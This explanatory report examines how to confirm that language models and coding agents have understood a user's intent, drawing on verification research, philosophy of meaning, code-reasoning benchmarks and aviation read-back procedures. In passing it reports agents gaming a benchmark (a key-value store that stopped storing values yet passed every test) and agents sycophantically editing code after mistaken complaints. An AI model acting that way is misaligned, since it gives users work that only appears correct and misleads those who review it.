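# Confirming that a language model has understood what a user wants before it acts

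## Syntax, meaning and intent

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code and commands, in reply to a request. A model that can also run commands, edit files or make purchases is an agent. People instruct these systems in ordinary language, which leaves a lot unsaid, so they need some way to confirm that the model has understood a task before it acts. They can't rely on the code working, because a program can be free of errors and still not do what the user had in mind.

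Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives a very small example. A user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers, and the list is `[1,2,3,2,4]`. A typical model replies with one line of Python:

`list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`

This keeps one copy of each number and returns `[1,2,3,4]`. But the user may have meant that any number occurring more than once should go entirely. Then the right answer is `[1,3,4]`, and the program should have been something like this:

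`[n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]`

Both lines are valid Python and both run. Nobody who looked at the code alone could tell which one was the mistake.

Syntax is the rules that determine whether a text is a well-formed program. Semantics is what a well-formed program does when it runs. The two lines above follow the same syntax but differ in semantics, and the choice between them depends on the user's intent, which is what the user wants the result to do, including anything they would say if asked but have not said. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*.

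### Four checks

"Does it work?" combines four questions. In the table below, the program is the `dict.fromkeys` line and the user wanted `[1,3,4]`. Somebody has also written a specification, which is a statement of what a program should do, but not how. The specification here is "the result contains each number in the list exactly once".

| Check | Who or what can perform it | Outcome here |
|---|---|---|
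| Does the text parse? | Compiler or interpreter | Pass |
| Does it run? | The computer, often under a test runner | Pass |
| Does it meet its specification? | Test runner (for chosen inputs) or proof checker (for all inputs) | Pass |
| Is the specification what the user meant? | The user | Fail |

The strength of the third check depends heavily on the tool. A test runner executes the program on inputs somebody picked, so a pass covers only those inputs. A proof checker is software that confirms each step of a mathematical argument, and a proof it accepts covers every possible input. This wider coverage doesn't help with the check in the last row.

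Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, showed that a program can provably meet its specification and still not do what the programmer wanted. Suppose a programmer wants to factor a number C and writes the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". The programmer proves that the program meets it, then tries the program on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1. With 1 excluded, the next version could return −1 and −14 and still meet the specification. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call such proofs proofs of correctness. They show that two formal descriptions agree, which he wanted to call "relative consistency". Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives a simpler example, a function named `inc`, for increment, that subtracts one.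 It is provably correct because its only specification is that it takes an integer and returns an integer.

A more careful specification helps, up to a point. For the stricter reading of "remove duplicates", Lahiri writes two formal conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. These conditions correctly reject `[1,2,3,4]`, but they accept `[4,3,1]` and even `[1,1,3,4]`, which hardly anyone would want from a program that removes duplicates.

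### Verification and validation

Engineers have long called the two sides of this divide verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a product matches its specification, and validation means checking whether it is the product people needed. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by B. W. Boehm, summarize them as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The first three rows of the table are verification and the last is validation.

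NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of its systems engineering guidance, treats verification and validation as separate processes with separate evidence. Verification shows that the product meets every "shall" statement in the requirements. Validation compares the product with what its customers and users expected, in the setting where they will use it. NASA wants the intended operators or users to carry out validation whenever possible. The chapter warns that systems sometimes pass verification but fail validation and then need extensive rework.

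Lahiri argues that a tool can't do the validating because the intent exists only in the user's head, which makes the user the only oracle for a specification's correctness. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument by pointing out that intent has no authoritative recorded form. Once somebody writes it down, the text is another specification, and whether it matches the intent is again in question.

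Krentsel and colleagues consider two ways around this. One is to record the user's verdict on everything the program could ever do. This fails partly because there are too many cases and partly because people often do not know their own requirements until they see one broken. A manager may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out a four-figure one. The other way is to train a substitute that predicts the user's verdicts. But a substitute can match every past verdict and still differ from the user on the next case, and the record would not reveal the difference. They had met the problem themselves. An agent asked to speed up a key-value store (a simple database that saves values under names) delivered a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test. Its program had stopped storing the values and instead regenerated them on demand, which worked because the benchmark's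 values were predictable. Nobody had written down the requirement that the store keep the values it was given.

The argument shows only that no tool can *certify* that a specification matches the user's intent. A tool may still guess well, and it can help the user decide. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), for instance, describes a framework in which automated analysis reports ambiguities and contradictions in the specification, and a human then approves the terms against which the software will be verified.

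### Compilers preserve meaning, models guess it

Some programmers see language models as the next step after compilers. People once wrote assembly, the processor's low-level language, then moved to languages such as C and let a compiler translate; now they can write English and let a model translate. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* argues that the analogy fails. A compiler may reorganise a program, but it must preserve the program's semantics, and any accidental change to them is a compiler bug. One C compiler, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves exactly as the semantics of the source program prescribe.

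No such proof is possible for an English request, because English has no fixed semantics to preserve. "Add error handling to this function" could mean catching exceptions, validating the input, returning error codes or writing to a log. Even a request to translate existing code can be ambiguous. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate into Python a C function that adds one to an integer, and all three produced the same obvious translation. In C, however, adding one to the largest representable integer has no defined result, while Python returns a larger integer. Whether this difference matters depends on what the original programmer was relying on, which can't be determined from the C code.

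Guessing what the user wants seems to be a bigger problem than nondeterminism, on which Trail of Bits puts much of the blame. Nondeterminism means that the same prompt can yield different code on different runs. The three models agreed with one another but were still guessing. A model that always returned `dict.fromkeys` would always be wrong for the user who wanted `[1,3,4]`.

A compiler preserves the meaning of a program, which may not be what the programmer intended. If a function named `inc` subtracts one, the compiled code will subtract one too.

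### Kinds of unclear request

Requests go wrong in several ways, and the remedies differ.

A request is *ambiguous* if it has two or more distinct readings. One example is "Remove duplicates". Another, from Krentsel and colleagues, is "Prioritize VIP traffic", which a networking team and a billing team would interpret differently.

*Underspecification* means that a request leaves open a choice that affects the result. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) asked two models to "return the unique elements in a list" without saying that the elements should be in ascending order. Every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden test for order. When they left the same requirement out of a request for the prime factors of a number, every solution passed, because the usual factoring method produces them in ascending order. An omission does harm only when the model's default differs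 from what the user wanted.

Researchers draw this distinction slightly differently. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete tasks, separates ambiguity from "missingness", the omission of a key requirement. *LHAW* (2026), which covers long tasks, reserves "underspecification" for requests that nobody could fulfil without the missing information, a stricter sense than this report's. In practice the categories overlap. "Unique elements" could also mean the elements that occur only once, which is Lahiri's ambiguity again, and only the visible test in *DevIntent* ruled out that reading.

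A clear and complete request can also *rest on a mistaken belief*. When Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that detects plagiarised code, crashed, the developer running it asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for help. Claude blamed a recursive function in the tool and rewrote it. The crash stopped, but the tool no longer produced any output. Vendetect had no such bug. The developer's own repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, and the Mac's file system could not keep them apart. Asking about the wording of the request would not have helped, because the error was a false belief about the cause of the crash. Agents tend to go along with such beliefs. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in its coding experiments, standard agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending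 on the model.

Sometimes a model cannot confirm what a user wants because the user has not yet decided. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives the example of a manager who asks a colleague to "look into the Henderson account." The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this is not what was needed but cannot say what was, then asks for a call to the client, and finally settles on a short summary for a meeting. Better wording of the first request would not have helped, because the manager did not yet know what they wanted. In such cases, a question can help the person decide.

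### Agents that act with little review

All of this is older than AI, but Lahiri gives two reasons why AI makes the intent gap matter more: models produce code faster than people can review it, and the code looks right, so the errors are harder to spot.

Misreadings appear to be common in real work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and extracted 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of these episodes, compared with 17.82% for faulty code. In 44.10% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important detail out of the request. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean a page that scrolls forever, but the developer wanted separate pages. These figures cover only misreadings that developers noticed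 and complained about in the chat.

Meanwhile, people approve fewer individual actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the user's approval with an automated check by default on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, which do not include writing a function that quietly returns the wrong list.

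The evidence on how often people review agents' finished work is mixed. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that between 43.1% and 56.2% of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that changed both an application and the systems it runs on were merged without outside review. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of repositories merging *all* their agent pull requests unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

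An unnoticed mistake also makes later work more likely to fail. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before, without telling them whether hidden tests had passed. The agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains, and a request that built on a missed mistake failed about twice as often. Those mistakes violated written specifications, so an outside test could have caught them, but a misreading that nobody has written a test for is harder to catch.

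Most such errors can still be repaired. Tang and colleagues judged that 90.50% of their episodes took up the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage, though the language model that assigned the severity labels matched human experts only 64% of the time. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions on its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions would take about eight that nobody can undo. A user who gets the wrong list back can ask again, but a question about duplicates no longer helps once the agent has emailed everyone on the list.

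## What valid code shows about understanding

When a model writes a program that runs and passes its tests, it seems to have understood the request. Philosophers and linguists have long disputed whether handling symbols correctly is ever enough for understanding, but much of that dispute is about a different kind of understanding from the one a user needs.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to software from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burnt one and storms out without paying. Such software could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that the software literally understood the story.

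Searle imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rulebook tells him which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are questions about a story, and his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the reasoning in roughly these steps:

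1. If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to whatever runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still understand no Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a broader version:

1. Programs are purely formal. They work on symbols by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents, in that thoughts are about things.
3. Working on symbols by shape does not by itself produce content.
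4. So no program can produce a mind by itself.

Searle's word for this content is *semantics*. Programmers use the same word for something humbler, what a program does when it runs.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, but still would not understand Chinese.

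The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block think that if Searle memorised the rules, there would be two speakers in one head. If people asked in Chinese how tall the speaker is, or what they had for breakfast, the answers would come from the program and its data, and they would not be true of Searle. So if anybody understands Chinese, it is somebody other than Searle, and his ignorance of the language doesn't settle whether anybody does. This seems enough to block Searle's conclusion, though it doesn't show that anybody understands Chinese.

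David Chalmers answered the broader argument about pure form with a parody. In it, recipes are purely formal, form is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't make a cake. This reasoning fails because a recipe has effects only when somebody follows it, just as a program has effects only when a machine runs it. A running computer is a physical system with causes and effects, so the argument about pure form does not obviously apply to it.

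For someone who just wants the right list back, the outcome of this debate matters less than it may seem. Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are perfect. If he is right, no test of behaviour could reveal the missing understanding, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, understanding would then add nothing to the purposes for which people use language. The man in the room could return `[1,3,4]` to the user who wanted it without understanding the request.

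### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made an argument that should worry users more, because it predicts wrong answers. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*. Each pair (*e*, *i*) in it links an expression *e* to a communicative intent *i*, something a speaker can use the expression to get across. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. A listener does this partly through the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context, and partly by guessing at the speaker's situation and state of mind. The argument then runs:

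1. Meaning links the form of language to intents, which concern things outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Form alone carries too little information to recover the link.
4. So a model that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

To make the third step plausible, Bender and Koller describe two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to write that after similar messages. But when a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, the octopus can't give any useful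 advice. When they put much the same question to GPT-2, an early language model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

A current model would give sensible advice about the bear, so either a model can learn more from form than Bender and Koller thought, or today's models learn from more than form. Bender and Koller accepted that their argument does not cover training data that links text to something else.

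In Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, a model learns from all the Java programs on GitHub, the code-sharing site, without access to a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs. Somebody then asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous because nothing in the training data shows what the programs do. They concede that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair an input with the expected output, and that a model could in principle work out the meaning of Java from those. But they thought its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret such tests.

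Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that words get their meaning from links to things. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" without having anything to point at. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends on the stamp's role among other concepts, such as paying for it and attaching it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. Text is full of evidence about such roles because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that models have all of human meaning. They think the octopus lacks some of what people know about coconuts, such as their appearance, but may know much of the rest.

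*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes another reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, which is that words do need a link to things, but the language community can supply it. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because others used the name before them, and a model that has learned from those people's writing may inherit the reference in the same way. In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in the field agreed that a model could come to understand language, in some non-trivial sense, from text alone.

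### A model that tracked its own programs

Jin and Rinard (2023) tested part of this question in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Each program followed five pairs of grids showing the robot's world before and after the program ran. The model was trained only to predict the next piece of text, and its training text didn't include the states in between, such as where the robot stood after its third command.

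Valid syntax proves little about whether a model has understood a request. Jin and Rinard let their model choose only from valid commands, so every program it wrote was well-formed. But for the first half of training, only about 10% of its programs were correct, and at one stage it answered every request with the same nine commands to pick up a marker. Its programs then became much more varied, while accuracy rose slowly to 25%. Nearly all the rest of the improvement came in the final quarter of training, and by the end 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

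Jin and Rinard then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, on the model's internal activity as it wrote programs. The probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The largest probe averaged 82.3% accuracy across these features. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy closely tracked the share of correct programs as both rose.

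Jin and Rinard tested whether the model's activity contained only a list of the commands so far, which the probe had learned to execute. They changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, "move" turned it left, and so on. They then trained new probes on the same activity to predict where the robot would have been under these rules. If the activity were only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. Instead, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 66.7% for the medium-sized probe and from 82.3% to 76.1% for the largest. The smaller drop for the largest probe means it may have been executing some of the commands itself, but the results are hard to explain if the model recorded only syntax.

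This answers Bender and Koller's remark about unit tests, since nobody had equipped the model to interpret the grids. It doesn't answer the strict form of the Java thought experiment, because the training text contained inputs and outputs. The programs were also very simple, with five commands and no loops or conditions.

### Predicting and comparing real programs

Researchers have since tested whether much larger models can work out what code does without running it. In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 2,400 pairs of programs and asked whether the two programs in each pair were equivalent, which roughly means that they give the same output for every input. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models did best when the two programs differed only in their variable names, with accuracy of up to 91.2%, but the best scores in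 the two hardest categories were 62.3% and 68.8%. Models also tended to judge two programs not equivalent when one was a heavily restructured version of the other, which suggests that they relied partly on appearance.

Some apparent failures are caused by wrong expected answers in the benchmark. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) examined cases where o4-mini, another OpenAI model, disagreed with the expected answer about programs in different languages. The model was right in 17 of these cases. In 11 others, it relied on a surface similarity and did not compare what the programs did.

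Predicting what one program does on one input is a narrower task, and *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) shows how much depends on the length of the run and on whether the model reasons before answering. The benchmark has 400 cases from 371 programs. In each case a model predicts the final output for an input that gives a short run and for one that gives a longer run. It also predicts the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model and the strongest in the test, had these scores:

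| What the model had to predict | With high reasoning | With reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables partway through a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

The longer runs also use different values and paths through the code, so length alone may not explain the drop. Still, a model can often get the final answer right on a short run and lose track of the variables on a longer one. In practice, an agent can run the code, so this weakness is less serious than it looks.

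The same benchmark paper cites a result from Meta's Code World Model, which learned partly from step-by-step records of Python programs running. In one comparison, adding those records raised the model's accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on a test of repairing real software barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. At least at that scale, knowing what code does is evidently a separate skill from doing useful work with it.

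A model can also reach the right answer about equivalence through a bad argument, so Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked five models for proofs that software could check. They wrote 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two invented languages with unfamiliar symbols, one of which also reverses the conditions in loops and branches. When the models reasoned in ordinary prose, each reached the correct verdict on at least 66% of the pairs, but every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Without help, the models produced acceptable proofs for 36% to 94% of the pairs, depending on the model.

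One example from Wang and colleagues pairs a loop for drawing the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, with a faster version of the same loop. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the two equivalent and gave a plausible explanation, but one step was wrong. It claimed that two variables, x and y, always match across the programs at the start of each pass through the outer loop. Wang and colleagues traced a run in which x and y were both 0 in one program but 5 and 0 in the other. Only someone prepared to redo the proof would have noticed the error. When the models received feedback from a checker on which steps had failed, overall acceptance rose from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%.

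Lin and Chen (2026) report a much worse result in *OEIS-Equiv*. They took 200 correct programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written for sequences of whole numbers and paired each with an odd-looking program for the same sequence that an automated search had found. They then asked six models to prove each pair equivalent in Lean, a proof-checking language. DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none of the 200, and no other model proved more than three. Standard one-line proof scripts could prove 21 of the pairs, including 13 that no model proved.

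Lin and Chen conclude that writing correct code and reasoning about it are different abilities. That may well be true of the models they tested, but those models had to write each Lean proof in one attempt with no feedback, so the test also measured how well they knew Lean. Wang and colleagues' strongest models proved nearly everything when they had a simpler proof format and a checker to correct them. The limit is probably due to particular models and working conditions rather than to language models in general.

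### Knowing the code and knowing the user

None of these tests involves a user, so a model could get full marks on all of them and still return the wrong list. Suppose it can predict the output of `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` for any list, explain every step, and prove the line equivalent to a longer program that uses a loop. The user who wanted `[1,3,4]` would still get `[1,2,3,4]`, and the model could not recognize the mistake from its knowledge of Python alone.

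Bender and Koller distinguish an expression's conventional meaning from what the speaker means by it. They note that the two are nearly the same in a programming language, because its designers made it unambiguous. In English they can differ. The conventional meaning of "remove duplicates" allows two readings, and the user intends only one. A model could know the conventional meaning of every English word and still have to guess which reading the user intends.

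Valid code doesn't show whether a system really understands language or whether it has understood a particular request, and these are separate questions. A human programmer who understands English and Python in every sense Searle could ask for might still choose the wrong reading of a request that has two. The man in Searle's Chinese Room, who understands none of the symbols he handles, might have a rulebook that leads him to the right one.

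The best evidence so far on how often models get the request wrong, and how often the code, comes from Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 the 148 tasks of BigCodeBench-Hard, a benchmark of Python tasks with complex instructions. They collected 191 bugs from the DeepSeek programs that failed the benchmark's tests and 203 from the Opus programs that did. They also translated each program into a plain-language description of what it does. Two experienced programmers independently judged whether a reader who didn't know Python could recognise each bug from its program's description, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

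| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs studied | 191 | 203 |
| Recognisable from a plain-language description | 156 (81.7%) | 169 (83.3%) |
| Visible only to someone who knows Python | 35 | 34 |

Most of the bugs, then, were in what the program did rather than in how it used Python. The rest were mainly technical mistakes, such as calling the wrong library function or misunderstanding what a function returns.

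Underspecified prompts were the largest single cause of the recognisable bugs. They accounted for between 43.6% and 46.7% of them, depending on the model, and somewhat more than a third of all the bugs in the study. In these cases the model made a plausible choice that nobody had confirmed. For example, a program might filter out records that the user expected to keep, or return a fallback value without comment when the user wanted an error message. Either program would look fine to a reviewer who did not know what the user wanted. The other recognisable bugs included missing steps, steps in the wrong order and wrong values.

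The two models come from different developers, yet their shares are very close. This suggests that the gaps were mostly in the prompts, and that a model better at Python would not necessarily fill them correctly. The count may be too low, because Yuan and colleagues put a bug in a separate category if the prompt left out only something a specialist in the field would take for granted.

The study has serious limits as evidence about users. The prompts come from a benchmark, so there was no user, and "intent" means whatever the benchmark's tests require. Some of those requirements may be arbitrary, in which case the model's choice was as good as the expected one. Two people judged the labels with the tests and error messages in front of them, and a bug is much easier to recognise when you already know it exists and roughly where it is. Yuan and colleagues had also built a review system around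 such descriptions, which gave them a reason to hope that the descriptions would reveal most bugs. Still, the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues examined show that omissions are common in real work too.

### What would count as evidence

If valid code says so little about intent, a user needs to look for behaviour that would probably have been different if the model had misread the request. The strength of such evidence is a ratio:

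*P*(behaviour | right reading) ÷ *P*(behaviour | wrong reading)

The ratio is the probability of seeing the behaviour if the model has the right reading, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model has the wrong one. A capable model will write code that runs in either case, so for valid code the ratio is close to 1 and the user learns almost nothing. The user also learns almost nothing from a badly chosen example, such as the list `[1,2,3]`, which both programs for removing duplicates return unchanged. Given `[1,2,3,2,4]`, only the program this user wanted returns `[1,3,4]`, so that result is strong evidence that the model has the right reading.

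Users can assess what the model writes about the task in the same way. "I'll remove the duplicates" fits both readings, just as "Cool idea, great job!" would have fitted almost anything A sent down the cable. Bender and Koller observe that A supplied all the meaning A found in the octopus's reply, and a user who reads their own intent into a vague confirmation is doing the same. "I'll drop every number that appears more than once, including its first copy" fits only one reading, so the user can tell whether it is the right one. If the model instead asks whether to keep one copy or none, it has shown that it recognized the choice, but it doesn't yet know which option the user wants.

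People may give fluent explanations too much weight. The faulty step in the Mandelbrot example sounded convincing and came with a correct verdict. An explanation of why a program suits the user can also be convincing but wrong, and no proof checker can test whether it is right.

Better evidence comes from requests that don't spell out what the user wants. Suppose two people ask a model to remove duplicates from a list with one customer number per order. One is preparing a mailing and wants each customer to appear once. The other is looking for customers who have ordered only once. If the model has information about their purposes and writes a different program for each, it is using that information as well as the wording of the request. If it writes `dict.fromkeys` both times, it is using its default, and the program suits the first user only by luck.

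## How people confirm that they have understood each other

People have developed ways to catch misunderstandings early. Psychologists use the term *grounding* for the process by which two parties establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. Air traffic controllers and hospitals have turned parts of this process into fixed procedures, and researchers have measured how often those procedures fail.

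### Presenting and accepting

Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued in *Contributing to Discourse* that people leave too much to chance if the speaker just says the right sentence and the listener just follows it. They took their examples from a large collection of British conversations secretly recorded in and around universities. In one, a man asks "how much does Norman get off". The other man says "pardon", hears the question again and replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". His reply answers the question and also shows that he took it to be about time off. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have known that he had misunderstood.

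Clark and Schaefer divide every contribution to a conversation into two phases:

1. **Presentation.** A says something, on the assumption that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding, A can believe that B has understood.
2. **Acceptance.** B gives evidence of believing that they have understood, and A either takes it as good enough or goes back to clear up the problem.

Both phases are over when the two people share the belief that B has understood what A meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Schaefer call this the grounding criterion. It doesn't require perfect understanding, and it is stricter for a bank account number than for gossip.

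*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) argues that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, as well as for signs of a problem. Many theories of conversation had assumed that people take silence as a sign of success and act only when they notice a problem. The paper replies that anyone who did this would often accept things with little justification.

Clark and Schaefer propose that people stop confirming because they expect each piece of evidence of understanding to be weaker than the one before. Otherwise the exchange would seem to be endless. If one person said "uh huh", the other would have to show that they had understood it, and the first would then have to understand that reply. In one example, a speaker gives a book's identification number, "F six two". The other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much", after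 which nothing needs confirming.

People also try to keep their combined effort low, so how they confirm understanding depends on the purpose and the medium. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number they had just heard in over 70% of cases. A woman giving a bank's address by telephone split it into six pieces and waited for a response after each. Small confirmations like these take more effort to type, and Clark and Brennan observe that people put more into each turn when it is harder to change speakers. In the British conversations, a new turn began after a median of 13 words. During longer turns, the listener put in a "yes" or an "m" after a median of nine words. Clark and Schaefer think units of this size let people fix problems before they get worse. Someone who types a page of instructions to an agent and comes back an hour later goes without nearly all of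 these checks.

### Which evidence is strongest

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column below applies them to a model asked to "remove duplicates".

| Evidence | In conversation | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | B keeps looking at A | No real equivalent in a text chat |
| Relevant next contribution | B answers A's question | It starts writing the program |
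| Acknowledgement | B nods or says "uh huh" | "Understood." |
| Demonstration | B shows what they took A to mean, for example by paraphrasing | "I'll drop every number that appears more than once." |
| Display | B repeats A's words exactly | "You want me to remove duplicates." |

"Understood" is weak evidence because B is only saying what they believe about their own understanding, and people who have misunderstood usually don't know it. In another of the recorded conversations, a speaker asks who evaluates a property, and the listener names the building society's surveyor. The speaker had meant to ask who decides the asking price. The listener would have been sincere if she had said "I understand", but her answer showed that she had misunderstood.

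For a model, exact repetition should not be at the top of the ranking. Clark and Schaefer distinguish between hearing the words and understanding what the speaker meant by them. An exact repetition mainly shows that the listener heard the words, which is what matters for a telephone number on a noisy line. A typed request reaches a model intact, so repeating it shows almost nothing, and a paraphrase that fits only one reading is much better evidence that the model understood.

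The relevant next turn, in the second row, also needs care when the listener is an agent. Clark and Brennan call it "ordinarily an excellent piece of positive evidence", and in conversation a wrong one does little harm, since the speaker can say "no, I meant" and try again. But an agent's next turn may be an action that nobody can undo.

### Read-back and hear-back in aviation

Pilots and air traffic controllers talk mostly by radio, where they can't see each other and a misheard number can put two aircraft on the same runway. They therefore use a fixed procedure:

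1. The controller addresses an aircraft by its call sign and gives an instruction.
2. The pilot repeats the critical parts, with the call sign. This is the *read-back*.
3. The controller listens and compares the read-back with the instruction. This is the *hear-back*.
4. If they differ, the controller corrects the pilot.
5. The controller watches whether the aircraft does what it was told.

Near-accidents show why a plain "roger" is not enough. In *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) analysed 386 reports that pilots and controllers had sent to a US safety database. In one, a first officer asked to fly direct to a navigation point. The controller said "unable, direct", but the captain heard "when able, direct". The first officer acknowledged with only the flight number, so the controller could not tell that the captain had misheard.

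Repeating the numbers isn't always enough either. A controller handling more than 17 aircraft told one of them to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The controller thought the pilot was turning from a heading of 310 to one of 270. But pilots give high altitudes in hundreds of feet, and this pilot meant leaving 31,000 feet for 27,000. The aircraft descended and came closer to other traffic than the rules allow. The pilot had repeated the right number without saying whether it was a heading or an altitude. Cardosi and colleagues recommend including a word that makes this clear, because "climbing to 230" is safer than "roger, 230".

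Wrong read-backs are rare. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of recordings from a centre that handles aircraft between airports. Controllers gave 1,169 instructions, and pilots read back nine (0.77%) wrongly. The controllers corrected seven of these, which left about one uncorrected error for every 600 instructions, although two errors are too few to give a reliable rate.

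Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) counted errors more strictly in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* and found more of them. In 51 hours of similar traffic, pilots substituted or transposed items in 4.0% of their responses and left something out in another 67.4%. Both kinds of error became more common as messages got longer, and substitutions and transpositions also increased when a message covered two or more topics, such as an altitude and a heading.

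Most omissions are probably harmless. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) examined 150 exchanges at New York's JFK airport to work out when software should raise an alarm, and found that controllers often let differences pass. One pilot's readback left out the instruction to turn right onto a taxiway, possibly because the airport diagram made the turn obvious. This illustrates the grounding criterion, since the controller wanted only enough evidence of understanding for the purpose, which didn't require an exact copy.

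### Errors that survive the read-back

In recordings that Cardosi and colleagues cite, controllers corrected only 66% of wrong read-backs on average. The share was 89% for controllers handling aircraft between airports but 50% for those directing aircraft on the ground. Workload may explain some of the missed errors, but a more basic cause is that more than 99% of read-backs are correct, so controllers hear what they expect to hear. One crew made two errors in a single read-back, and the controllers caught only one.

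These missed read-backs made up 47% of the 407 errors in the safety reports. In another 25%, the pilot gave no read-back. The figures come from voluntary reports of incidents serious enough to write up, so they do not show how often each error occurs in normal traffic.

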